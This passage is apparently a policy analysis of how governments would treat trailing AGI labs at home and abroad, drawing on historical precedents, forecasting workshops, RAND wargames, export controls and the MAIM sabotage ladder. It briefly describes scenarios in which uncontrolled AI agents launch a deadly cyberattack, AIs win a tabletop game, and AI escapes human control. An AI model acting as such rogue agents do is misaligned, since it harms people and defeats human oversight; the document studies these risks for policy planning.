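In June 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that gave anyone with a personal computer strong encryption. Copies soon went abroad. A criminal investigation into whether he had broken export law began about 20 months after the release, and prosecutors dropped it in 1996 without charging him.

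Officials also tried to promote a form of encryption they could control. They persuaded AT&T to build its new telephone scrambler around the government's Clipper chip, which encrypted calls but gave the government a way to obtain the keys. Few customers wanted the product. A researcher found a flaw in the chip in 1994, and the government later abandoned it. In 2000, the government lifted most export limits on encryption.

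This case is a good guide to what would happen to an open-weight AGI, but it applies poorly to the two domestic rivals while they are still training, because officials could find their data centres and cut off the power.

### What the delays have in common

| Case | Trigger | Time to act | What happened to domestic rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private radio | US enters the war, April 1917 | Same day | The Navy ran useful stations and silenced amateurs; equipment makers grew |
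| Aircraft patents | US enters the war, April 1917 | 3½ months | Kept building aircraft under shared patents |
| Bomb project | Warning reaches Roosevelt, October 1939 | Nearly 3 years to Army control | University teams merged; the Navy's small project continued |
| Atomic Energy Act | Hiroshima, August 1945 | 12 months to signature, 17 to take effect | No private bomb projects existed |
| Encryption software | Release of PGP, June 1991 | About 20 months to an investigation | The technology spread |

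Only the two responses to the declaration of war came within four months. Nobody disputes the date of a declaration of war or the destruction of a city, although officials still took a year after the city's destruction to establish the atomic monopoly. Einstein's letter and the release of PGP were more like the arrival of AGI, because officials first had to work out whether they mattered.

The best developer's success did not lead the government to close the second-best in any of these cases. The government kept rivals that could add to production or might have the better method, and silenced those it considered useless or a nuisance. Its closure of gold mines in 1942 followed the same logic. This only weakly supports the predictions in which the two domestic labs survive, because no American government has yet faced a second private developer about to acquire something as dangerous as an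 atomic bomb.

### Attempts to find a base rate

One exploratory study tried to measure how often the government ends up in control of a new technology, which a few well-known cases can't show. It used a weighted total of 27.5 important innovations from 1886 to 2023. The list combined technologies with uses across the economy, ambitious technologies that a scientific field was openly trying to build, and technologies with both civilian and military uses. The US government counted as controlling an innovation if it could make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment.

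By that definition it controlled 28% of them. The rate was 35% during the world wars and the Cold War and 19% at other times. It was 38% for projects that would cost more than a billion dollars at today's scale and 24% for cheaper ones. AGI will probably be expensive too, and giving the expensive projects triple weight raised the overall rate to 31%.

These numbers are uncertain. The 38% comes from three of eight projects, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 76%.

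One critic objected to how the study scored government control. The aeroplane scored zero because the Wright brothers worked privately, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman all built for the government during the Second World War. Human genome sequencing also scored zero, although the US government started, largely funded and directed the Human Genome Project. By the same rule, the critic said, AI could never count as government-controlled, because the inventors of neural networks had little to do with the government. The study's author replied that the labels were approximations and that nobody knows which stage of AGI's development will be crucial.

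That is a reasonable defence of a rough estimate, but the criticism is especially damaging when the question is about rivals. A government can have no part in an invention and still decide what happens to the companies that come second, as happened with aircraft in 1917, a case the study counts as zero.

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a more systematic attempt, a three-hour forecasting workshop run by the think tank IAPS. The 11 participants were six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy, whose past employers included the Pentagon, the CIA and AI companies. They considered an AI system that makes the research of leading AI teams ten times faster (*s* = 10 in the earlier calculations). Assuming that someone in the United States would build the first such system by the end of 2035, they estimated the chance that a government-led project would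 do it. A project counted as government-led only if officials decided when training started and stopped and also acquired the finished model.

The average answer was 34%, with the experts at 40% and the forecasters at 28%. Participants were very uncertain, and their 90% intervals ran on average from 11% to 61%. They divided the 34% as follows:

- a government-led consortium of two or more labs, 14%
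- a single private contractor, 9%
- a government lab, 4%
- a company nationalised during development, 4%
- a company legally compelled to build the system, 3%

Before settling on these numbers, the participants saw data on 35 past American innovations. The government had led 40% of the general-purpose technologies, 57% of those with civilian and military uses, 63% of the ambitious scientific projects and 78% of the megaprojects, but only 23% of historic AI developments. A statistical tool that weighted the five groups equally gave a 59% chance of a government-led project. The participants evidently expected AI to follow the historical pattern less closely than this estimate implied.

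These rates are mostly much higher than the 28% in the exploratory study, partly because the workshop's organisers left out innovations developed outside the United States. It makes sense to include foreign inventions when asking whether the US government will control the first AGI anywhere, but to exclude them when assuming that an American company is ahead, as in the running example. Even so, the two results differ too much for either to be treated as a measurement.

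One of the main reasons participants doubted that the government would lead was that it might not act in time. Four thought the tenfold system might arrive within a few years, before a slow-moving government had a plan. Three thought officials were more likely to acquire such a system after a company had built it and officials had realised its importance. One suggested that officials might not notice a tenfold speed-up.

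Some comments bear more directly on the companies trailing the leader. Four participants preferred a consortium because the government would not want to pick a winner and would want expertise from across the industry. Another described a scenario close to the takeover prediction, in which the government bans AGI research at private companies and hires their staff into its own lab. The participants gave a government lab project only a 4% chance, and four pointed out that such labs are far behind the companies in chips and especially in talent.

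The 34% is useful as a rough estimate of how likely officials are to have their own people in charge of the leading project when the first system exists and the four months begin. Those officials would know about AGI at once and would probably have thought about the project's competitors. The figure is not the probability that the government would close those competitors. A consortium might take in two labs and ignore a third, and a government could use a private contractor without interfering with the contractor's rivals. The workshop also excluded what officials might do after that point.

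### What players did in simulated AGI crises

The research organisation RAND has made the largest effort to rehearse such a crisis. Rich Girven of RAND reports 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totalling more than 1,400 hours of play. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. In the usual format, 10 to 16 people spend two hours as members of the National Security Council, with a facilitator playing the national security adviser. They discuss options their fictional staff have prepared and recommend a course of action to the president.

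*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario that begins much like the running example. Players first learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading US company then announces that it has crossed a threshold it calls AGI and asks the government for direct support.

Players had to decide whether to believe the company. They wanted the government to be able to check such claims and judge quickly whether being first would give a lasting advantage. Many wanted to remove constraints on AI companies through investment, looser energy rules and access to sensitive or classified data. Those who thought the first to have AGI would gain a decisive advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of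 the lead over China for an understanding with Beijing.

RAND's summary of the six runs mentions no decision about the company's American rivals, and it's hard to tell why. Players might not have thought closing the rivals was worth discussing, or the idea might not have come up because of how the exercise was set up. The scenario directed their attention to China and a company asking for help, and they were choosing among options their staff had presented. In a two-hour meeting, they would be unlikely to consider shutting down Google's AI lab unless that option was on the list.

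Other RAND exercises address the question less directly. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report four runs of an exercise in which a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and officials learn a week later that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out. Players disagreed sharply about what to do until they knew who was responsible. They would have fought China if it was to blame, but would have wanted its help against a rogue AI. They also wanted a plan ready in advance, and said the United States had neither thought one through nor prepared for one. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, cover ten exercises with 119 participants about a virus designed with AI. Their proposals include monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities, which would help a government find lagging projects but doesn't show what it would do about them.

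The players were also not always the kind of people who would make the decision. Of the 50 participants in the four cyberattack exercises, 17 were current or former government officials, including all 11 in one exercise but only one of 12 in another. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, who may know more about AI than a typical cabinet secretary but have less experience of being held responsible for a decision. Girven describes the purpose as "not prediction but preparedness", and the results are more convincing as a guide to preparation than as a forecast.

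Two other games let people play companies as well as governments, which should make them more informative about rivalry between labs. In Intelligence Rising, teams acting as the United States, China and AI developers race to build more powerful systems. Its organisers drew lessons from 43 games over four years, emphasising unstable races, international agreements, cybersecurity and sudden crises. The lessons don't include how often governments closed the company in second place.

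The AI Futures Project also runs tabletop games. A participant in two of them said the results depended heavily on the character assigned to each government. In one game, the US president was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the participant expects a real one to be. The president led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China's leaders were worried and competent while the American players behaved more normally, and the AIs won easily. That game started about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to act.

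During that second game, the leading US company's systems grew from about a fifth of the world's AI population to slightly more than half. In *AI 2027*, the leader's share of compute rises similarly when the president shuts down its rivals. But the participant doesn't attribute the growth in the game to such a decision, or describe how the American government treated trailing labs. Missiles destroyed many of the world's data centres at one point, so the leader's share could have grown for other reasons.

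The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* describes one plan for a United States without a strong international agreement. The government would build a lead of at least a year and use that time to make AI safe. It would coordinate with willing AGI projects and sabotage unwilling ones, so two cooperative American labs could both keep working. The plan is a recommendation, and nobody has published evidence that officials under pressure would follow it.

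### Four months on a government's calendar

Aschenbrenner expects the government to respond to AGI roughly as it responded to Covid. In Situational Awareness, he describes that response as "late, crude, blunt", but dramatic once the threat was close enough.

The dates from 2020 make his comparison more precise. The United States announced its first confirmed case on 21 January and declared a national emergency 52 days later, on 13 March. Operation Warp Speed, the programme to develop vaccines, began on 15 May, after 115 days. On the same schedule, domestic rivals four months behind the leader would face an emergency order about halfway through those four months, and a large national programme would begin a week before they reached AGI. If the rivals were only three months behind, they would reach AGI before the programme began.

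Warp Speed also backed six vaccine developers at once, because nobody knew which vaccines would work. Officials who already had a working AGI would have less need for a second, and an extra AGI project might be dangerous in a way that an extra vaccine company is not.

Officials can act faster when they think they have only days. On 13 October 2008, four weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the Treasury secretary called the heads of nine large banks to a meeting and pressed them to accept government investment. All nine agreed by that evening. He included the stronger banks so that taking the money would not reveal which banks were weak. A president could similarly call in the heads of three AI labs and give them all the same terms. That would be closer to the predicted controls on every lab than to a takeover.

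But Congress had created the fund behind that offer ten days earlier, so officials had the money and the legal power. Speed in the other cases also depended on preparation. Wilson already had the 1912 law, and Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 largely by drawing on existing proposals. A new law to close AGI projects might pass within four months if a draft was ready and something terrible had happened. Otherwise, it would more likely take about a year, as Congress needed in 1945–46.

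The president can move faster alone, although signing an order doesn't put it into effect. Commerce restricted Fable 5 three days after its release, using a power and an office it already had. The voluntary testing scheme that Mythos prompted was much slower, and the deadline for agencies to set it up fell between three and four months after the model's preview.

The time needed for a halt depends on several steps that have to happen in order. The following figures are guesses, but they show where the time might go:

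| Step | Quick response | Slow response |
|---|---|---|
| Officials learn that the leader may have AGI | 0 days (the company tells them) | 45 days |
| Testers convince senior officials | 14 days | 45 days |
| The president decides what to do about the rivals | 7 days | 30 days |
| Agencies write and deliver the order | 3 days | 14 days |
| Total | 24 days | 134 days |

If rivals lag by four months, or about 122 days, the order stops them 98 days before they would reach AGI in the quick case and arrives 12 days after they reach it in the slow case. Most of the difference comes from the first two steps, when officials are still finding out what has happened. Embedded evaluators who could report to the government would shorten those steps, saving more time than a faster way of drafting orders.

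The quick response also depends on someone advising the president about the rivals and on the rivals being on the agenda. The Super Intelligence Force's report could help if it included a plan for dealing with them.

A government would need more time to prepare to run a rival project than to stop one. The Navy could take over radio stations in a day because it already operated many of its own. Federal labs have no comparable experience with frontier AI. An official could order a company to switch off its training run without understanding the model, but would need the company's engineers to move the model into a national project. Unless the companies cooperate, halting their projects within four months is therefore much more feasible than consolidating them.

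Officials could also use a quick, mild measure to gain time for a slower, harsher one. If they asked both domestic rivals in the first week to pause for a month, and both agreed, a four-month lag would become five. The companies might accept a short pause even if they would fight a permanent one in court. Officials could then ask for another month while they argued about what to do. But after two months of pauses, the rivals would be level with the Chinese lab in the running example, and after a third, the Chinese lab would reach AGI before them. The rivals would then have a strong argument for restarting, and the government would have an equally strong reason to want their chips.

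## What governments would do about projects abroad

US court orders and chip allocations have no force in China. To stop the Chinese lab in the running example, which is six months behind the leader, the US government could deny the lab chips, sabotage it, threaten China or offer a bargain. Any of these would have to take effect within six months. Otherwise, the US would have to accept that China would soon have AGI too.

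### Denying the lab chips

The US government already restricts China's access to chips. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the best chip China could buy, with a licence, was still Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

A new rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also restricts the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It is meant to stop them from using data centres in third countries to get round existing controls (BIS, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will provide a Chinese company with more computing power than roughly 760 H200s. A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of chips or more, so any rental large enough for one would exceed that limit.

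The rule can also affect chips already abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the operator of a foreign data centre needs permission if it starts using its US chips to serve a Chinese company above the limit. The United States could therefore try to take away computing power that a Chinese lab was already using or about to use.

But cutting off access to rented chips takes time. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a 90-day transition period for existing arrangements. If Washington introduced a similar rule on the day the leader reached AGI, the Chinese lab would not lose any chips it was already renting until about three of its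 six months had passed.

The table shows how much that delay would matter if the lab's progress is proportional to its compute and the lab can't replace any compute it loses.

| Share of compute the lab rents abroad | Lab reaches AGI if it loses this at once | Lab reaches AGI if it loses this after three months |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 6 | Month 6 |
| A quarter | Month 8 | Month 7 |
| Half | Month 12 | Month 9 |
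| Three-quarters | Month 24 | Month 15 |

A lab that trained its final model inside China would lose nothing. The Chinese government could also protect a lab that depended on foreign data centres by giving it chips from other Chinese companies.

The United States has been slow to close such gaps. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that an October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China but did not expressly mention rentals. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and Chinese companies rented time on them. The new rule came three years later, although BIS now maintains that the old one had always prohibited these rentals. Restricted chips also get past the controls. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*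 mentions that Nvidia's advanced B300 chips were found in a data centre used by China Telecom, a state-owned company.

Denying China chips would probably do more to limit its use of AGI than to stop it from getting AGI, because a lab with fewer chips could run fewer copies of the system. Years of earlier restrictions would contribute more to that disadvantage than anything the US government did after the leading developer reached AGI.

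### Threats and attack: the nuclear record

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. Its lead of more than four years was about eight times the Chinese lab's lag in the example, but the United States didn't stop the Soviet programme.

After the Second World War, some Americans wanted to use force to stop unfriendly countries from building atomic weapons. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, says that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union. Historians disagree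 about whether Russell wanted to carry out strikes or only to threaten them. President Truman's government never adopted the idea, and a major strategy review in April 1950 rejected it.

A preventive war would also have been hard to win. The United States had only about a dozen atomic bombs in mid-1947. In May 1949 a committee of US officers concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not by themselves make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could also have invaded western Europe in response.

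Officials also thought they had more time. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953. Spies had helped the Soviet programme, and its first bomb closely copied an American design. Officials could similarly overestimate how long a Chinese AI lab would take to catch up if the lab had stolen the leader's weights.

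The United States came closer to attacking China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow ask whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would take action against it or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. US officials considered air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan, but a State Department study in April 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would change too little to justify the risks. On 15 September President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack, and China tested one on 16 October.

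China was a much easier target then. It had no nuclear weapons and had fallen out with its Soviet ally. It now has hundreds of nuclear warheads, so bombing a Chinese data centre would risk nuclear war for a delay of perhaps a few months. The states that have suffered preventive strikes on nuclear facilities, such as Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, could not respond with nuclear weapons.

A threat takes fewer resources than an attack and can work quickly. In 1962 the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba after a 13-day crisis. But American spy planes could photograph those missiles, and Kennedy secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Satellite images can't show whether a data centre is training AGI, so Beijing could agree to stop and then continue.

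The nuclear record is therefore strong evidence against an American military attack on the Chinese lab. It is weaker evidence about milder action, because AGI differs from the bomb in ways that could make political leaders less patient. Unlike the bomb, AGI might speed up all later research. A second AGI might also offer little protection against a rival already far ahead, whereas a small Soviet arsenal could deter the United States despite its larger one. And AGI could let its owner attack a rival project without killing anyone, by hacking it.

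A government can accept a rival's project abroad and still respond to it, as Washington did after the Soviet atomic test in 1949. Five months after the test, Truman ordered work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. Some scientists thought the existing weapons laboratory at Los Alamos was too slow, so in 1952 the government opened a second one at Livermore to compete with it. A foreign rival's success thus led the government to add a domestic project rather than close one, although the parallel with private companies is imperfect because the government ran both laboratories.

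### Sabotage by the leader, and of the leader

American hackers could try to damage the Chinese lab's training run. They would have a better chance of slowing the lab within six months than diplomats or export officials would, especially if they had AGI to help them. But one successful attack might not cause much delay. If the lab took two months to notice the damage, it could go back to an earlier saved copy and reach AGI in about month eight. It would then look for further intrusions and might disconnect its computers from outside networks.

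Stuxnet, the best-known example of such sabotage, took years to prepare. It destroyed about 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Iran replaced them within months and kept enriching.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang focus more on sabotage of the leading project. They argue that any great power would disable a rival's project before it produced an AI that could dominate that power or escape human control. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack first.

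They describe a ladder of increasingly severe attacks:

1. Spies read a developer's messages and learn about its staff and buildings.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage a training run, for instance by corrupting data or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or bombs hit data centres or power plants.
5. The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

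The leader could not easily protect itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could push a project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. The data centre would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders. In the example, the leader couldn't build one before the Chinese lab caught up.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think governments could make the standoff safer by agreeing in advance on what each kind of attack means, building data centres away from cities, and allowing inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary consumer service by mistake. They expect the standoff to delay superintelligence and give states a reason to negotiate, but don't want it to last indefinitely.

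This argument counts against merging the leader's domestic rivals into a national project. The paper warns that a government project in the desert would be easy to see by satellite and would alarm China. Three separate companies would look less like a bid for dominance and would be harder to disable all at once. If saboteurs stopped the leader, a US company three months behind could take its place.

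But the standoff may not be stable. Barnett and Scher point out that it requires projects to be secure enough to keep AGI from criminals and terrorists, but not so secure that rival states can't watch and sabotage them. Watching and sabotaging projects are probably both easy while frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but either could become harder.

Beijing would also find it hard to time an attack. It would have to recognise which project was dangerous before that project succeeded, and even American experts can't agree on what counts as AGI. If Beijing attacked too early, it might start a conflict over an ordinary model. Once the leader had copied AGI to data centres around the country, destroying the one where it was trained would achieve little. The leader could also use AGI to find weaknesses in its own networks, so Chinese hackers might have their best chance before AGI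 arrived. That would tempt Beijing to attack early, making the standoff more dangerous than the nuclear one it is modelled on, in which each side can wait because it could still retaliate after an attack.

Secrecy also makes deterrence harder. A government that disguises an attack as a software fault avoids retaliation, but the victim won't know it is being warned to stop. An open attack makes the warning clear but invites a response. The threat of sabotage gives the leader good reason to expect interference from China, but not to be confident that either side would stop.

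### A bargain between Washington and Beijing

The United States tried to bargain over the atomic bomb while it was still the only country that had one. In June 1946 its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control dangerous atomic work and inspect every country. States that broke the rules could not veto their punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working.

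Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have had to accept inspections and stop its own atomic bomb programme while the United States kept its weapons and its knowledge of how to make more. The Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed first, and the plan had effectively failed by the end of 1946.

An American offer made after the leader reached AGI would have a similar flaw. If Washington asked China to halt its lab but kept using AGI itself, China would have to accept staying behind. That would be true even if both sides stopped training, because the United States would still have AGI. To make the offer fair, Washington would have to stop using the leader's system, share it or put it under joint control, just when it was most valuable. The leader would have to give up less in a deal made before either side had AGI.

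Negotiators can move fast once they agree on what to check. In July 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took less than two weeks to settle the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, though they had been discussing a test ban since 1958. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. A limit on AI training would probably face the same obstacle, so six months would be enough only if the two governments had already worked out how to verify it.

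The United States and China have started talking, but not about such limits. At a meeting in Washington in September 2026, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings.

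Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a warm, hour-long meeting despite friction over the new chip restrictions. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

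The agreement covers how armies use AI but doesn't limit what either country can build, and Bessent said competition would continue. Trump told leaders at the same summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

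The incident channel could still matter in a crisis. If an AI system attacked Chinese networks without orders, an American official could tell Beijing so before it assumed Washington had ordered the attack. But Washington would have little reason to announce through the channel that a US company had AGI, since the news would give China a reason to sabotage the company or speed up its own lab. The Cairo Review expected the dialogue to help more with crisis management than with arms control, and nothing since then suggests otherwise.

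Seth Herd has proposed a different bargain, in which the United States and China would jointly keep AGI from everyone else. He compares it to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which the United States and the Soviet Union kept their own nuclear weapons but worked to stop other countries from getting them. The two governments could promise to share the wealth from AGI, and could use AI surveillance and hacking against anyone who tried to build it secretly. Herd thinks their advantage over other states in precision weapons and intelligence could let them enforce this, but admits it would be difficult and could concentrate power dangerously.

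Under his proposal, the United States would let the Chinese lab continue and accept China as the second owner of AGI, much as it accepted the Soviet Union as a nuclear power long before the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. That treaty came 23 years after the first bomb, when five countries had already tested nuclear weapons, so two governments could easily take longer than six months to agree on how to treat the rest of the world.

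The proposal could also affect the leader's domestic rivals more than the Chinese lab. Washington could hardly ask Beijing to close the smaller Chinese labs while leaving three American companies free to build AGI and publish the weights. It might have to strictly control or close those companies to get Beijing's agreement. An administration that wanted a quick deal would probably offer controls, which the companies could accept more easily than closure.

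### Friendly laggards and states without a leading lab

The US government would have less difficulty with a lagging lab in an allied country. It could offer the lab money, chips and a place in a joint project, and the allied government could use its own laws to make the lab accept.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a joint project in which the United States, its allies and leading Western companies would share the cost of frontier training. Possible members include Britain, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies who contributed more got earlier deliveries and more access to the technology, though that programme ran late and over budget.

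Belfield ranks the allied project against purely private and purely national ones on seven qualities. He puts it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding an adversarial race and resistance to misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. These are his own judgements, offered as a contribution to a debate. Including more countries would give spies more places to look. He thinks a joint project between the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable, because AI has far more military uses than the physics experiments that rival countries have shared.

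The partnership would begin with a pilot and grow in stages, absorbing the remaining projects only near the end. Belfield expects institutions like this to take years or decades to build. If one already existed when the leader reached AGI, a lagging project in a friendly country could join it. Otherwise, Washington would more likely make a quick private deal with that country's government.

Countries without a leading lab would have some leverage. The Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and Taiwan makes most of the best chips. Either could hurt the leader's future growth by withholding supplies, but the leader would keep the chips it already had. Within six months, the threat would mainly influence an administration that was thinking about the following year. Both countries would also risk losing American military protection, which Taiwan in particular could hardly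 do without.

Countries with large data centres could let a lagging lab use them. Belfield warns that a state might become an unregulated "compute haven" and suggests withholding advanced chips from it. The US government already treats some countries as risks. Its November rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though US-based companies are exempt if they report what they receive. A government in one of these countries could help enforce the rule in return for better access to American AI, or ignore violations and keep its Chinese customers.

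Other governments would probably try to buy access to AGI, run an open-weight version, or steal a closed one. None of this would stop the leading developer, but it could give a government some of the benefits of AGI without its own research programme.

### What Beijing would do with its own labs

The Chinese government can act against a company faster than Washington usually does. In November 2020 it stopped the stock market debut of the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. In July 2021 it ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi four days after the company listed its shares in New York. Didi lost access to new customers, but the state did not nationalise it. Beijing could halt a second Chinese AI lab well within six months.

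Beijing would be less likely to want to halt China's AI projects. An essay in the Cairo Review calls its approach to AI companies "state steering". Besides granting licences, contracts and chips, the government can send companies instructions through Communist Party channels. State-owned companies are building large computing centres, and the national plan for 2026–2030 covers buying and leasing computing power, evaluating models, and monitoring and directing the use of compute. The essay describes this as a "strategic exoskeleton" around private companies.

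Seizing a lab could weaken it, because Chinese labs depend on talented engineers who could work elsewhere, open exchanges with other researchers, and the freedom to change products quickly. A nationalised lab might have more chips but lose its best people and spend its time reporting to officials. Official policy reflects this concern by stressing pay, movement between companies and research institutes, and support for private business. The same concerns apply to a merger, because engineers who had competed for years would have to work under one management in the middle of a race.

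The essay lists conditions that could lead Beijing to take harder measures:

- A lab becomes strategically indispensable but resists state guidance.
- A model causes a serious safety incident or political trouble.
- War or an acute crisis breaks out, for instance over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten access to computing power.
- US or allied labs cross a dangerous threshold while China depends on private companies whose interests differ from the state's.
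- Chinese labs use foreign data centres or capital in ways that Beijing finds unacceptable.

If a Chinese lab reached AGI first, it would soon be indispensable, and Beijing would want officials inside it whether or not the lab resisted. But this would give Beijing little reason to close the lagging labs. It might leave them open to find commercial uses for AI, or tell them to help the leading lab.

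If an American company reached AGI first, as in the running example, that would immediately meet the condition about US labs, which the Cairo Review essay describes as perhaps the most important. Even then, the essay predicts tighter licensing, compulsory government access and control over who gets chips before any formal takeover.

Beijing could speed up the leading Chinese lab through control over chips alone. Suppose it doubled the lab's compute by taking chips from other Chinese companies. If progress were proportional to compute, the lab would reach AGI in month three instead of month six, the same month as the leader's two US rivals if they were left open. Even if Washington closed those rivals, the leader would be the only AGI developer for no longer than if Washington had done nothing. In practice, moving the work to new machines would take time, and extra chips wouldn't speed up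 every part of the research, so month four or five is more plausible.

The two governments' choices could also reinforce each other. Chinese analysts already read the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a sign that Washington will not let a private company's principles limit national security, and many American analysts believe that Chinese labs are effectively state projects. Beijing would see a US order to merge the three leading labs as preparation for a military contest. It might then pool its own chips sooner and reach AGI earlier, even though the US had ordered the merger to stay ahead of China.

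Recent Chinese policy favours independence from American technology, sometimes in ways that hurt Chinese labs. In 2025 regulators told large technology companies to stop buying some Nvidia chips designed for the Chinese market, and authorities reportedly advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to travel to the United States. Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while the country built up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. He has an interest in making the US restrictions look successful, and renting chips abroad may also have reduced Chinese companies' demand for H200s. But a government trying to win a race within months would have told its labs to buy every H200 they could get. Beijing seems to have been preparing for a longer contest, though American AGI could quickly change its approach.

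### Open-weight models

Because nobody can recall published weights, governments have to act before publication. Afterwards they can only limit the damage.

Beijing would be a difficult partner in preventing a release. In July 2026 Xi urged countries to take advantage of open-source AI, and he later proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran. Open models also win China users abroad. When Washington cut off access to Fable 5, it gave foreign governments and companies a reason to prefer a Chinese model that American officials could not switch off. The Cairo Review warns that tighter US control of American labs could therefore spread open models faster.

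A Chinese government that recognised a model as AGI would probably stop its developer from publishing the weights, for the same reasons that Washington would. Chinese dissidents, foreign armies and every American lab could use the model, and the party could not withdraw it if it caused unrest. A ban on publishing AGI weights is the most promising subject for a quick agreement between the two governments, since each could keep its own AGI and could easily see if the other side published one. The remaining danger is that officials allow the release of a model they consider harmless, and users then find out what it can do.

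After a release, chips would still limit how widely people could use the model. If one copy needed 16 advanced chips at $30,000 each, the chips would cost $480,000, which a criminal organisation could afford. Chips for a thousand copies would cost $480 million. Governments could monitor large chip purchases and require cloud companies to check their customers. This would make it harder to run AGI at scale but would not stop a small group from running one copy.
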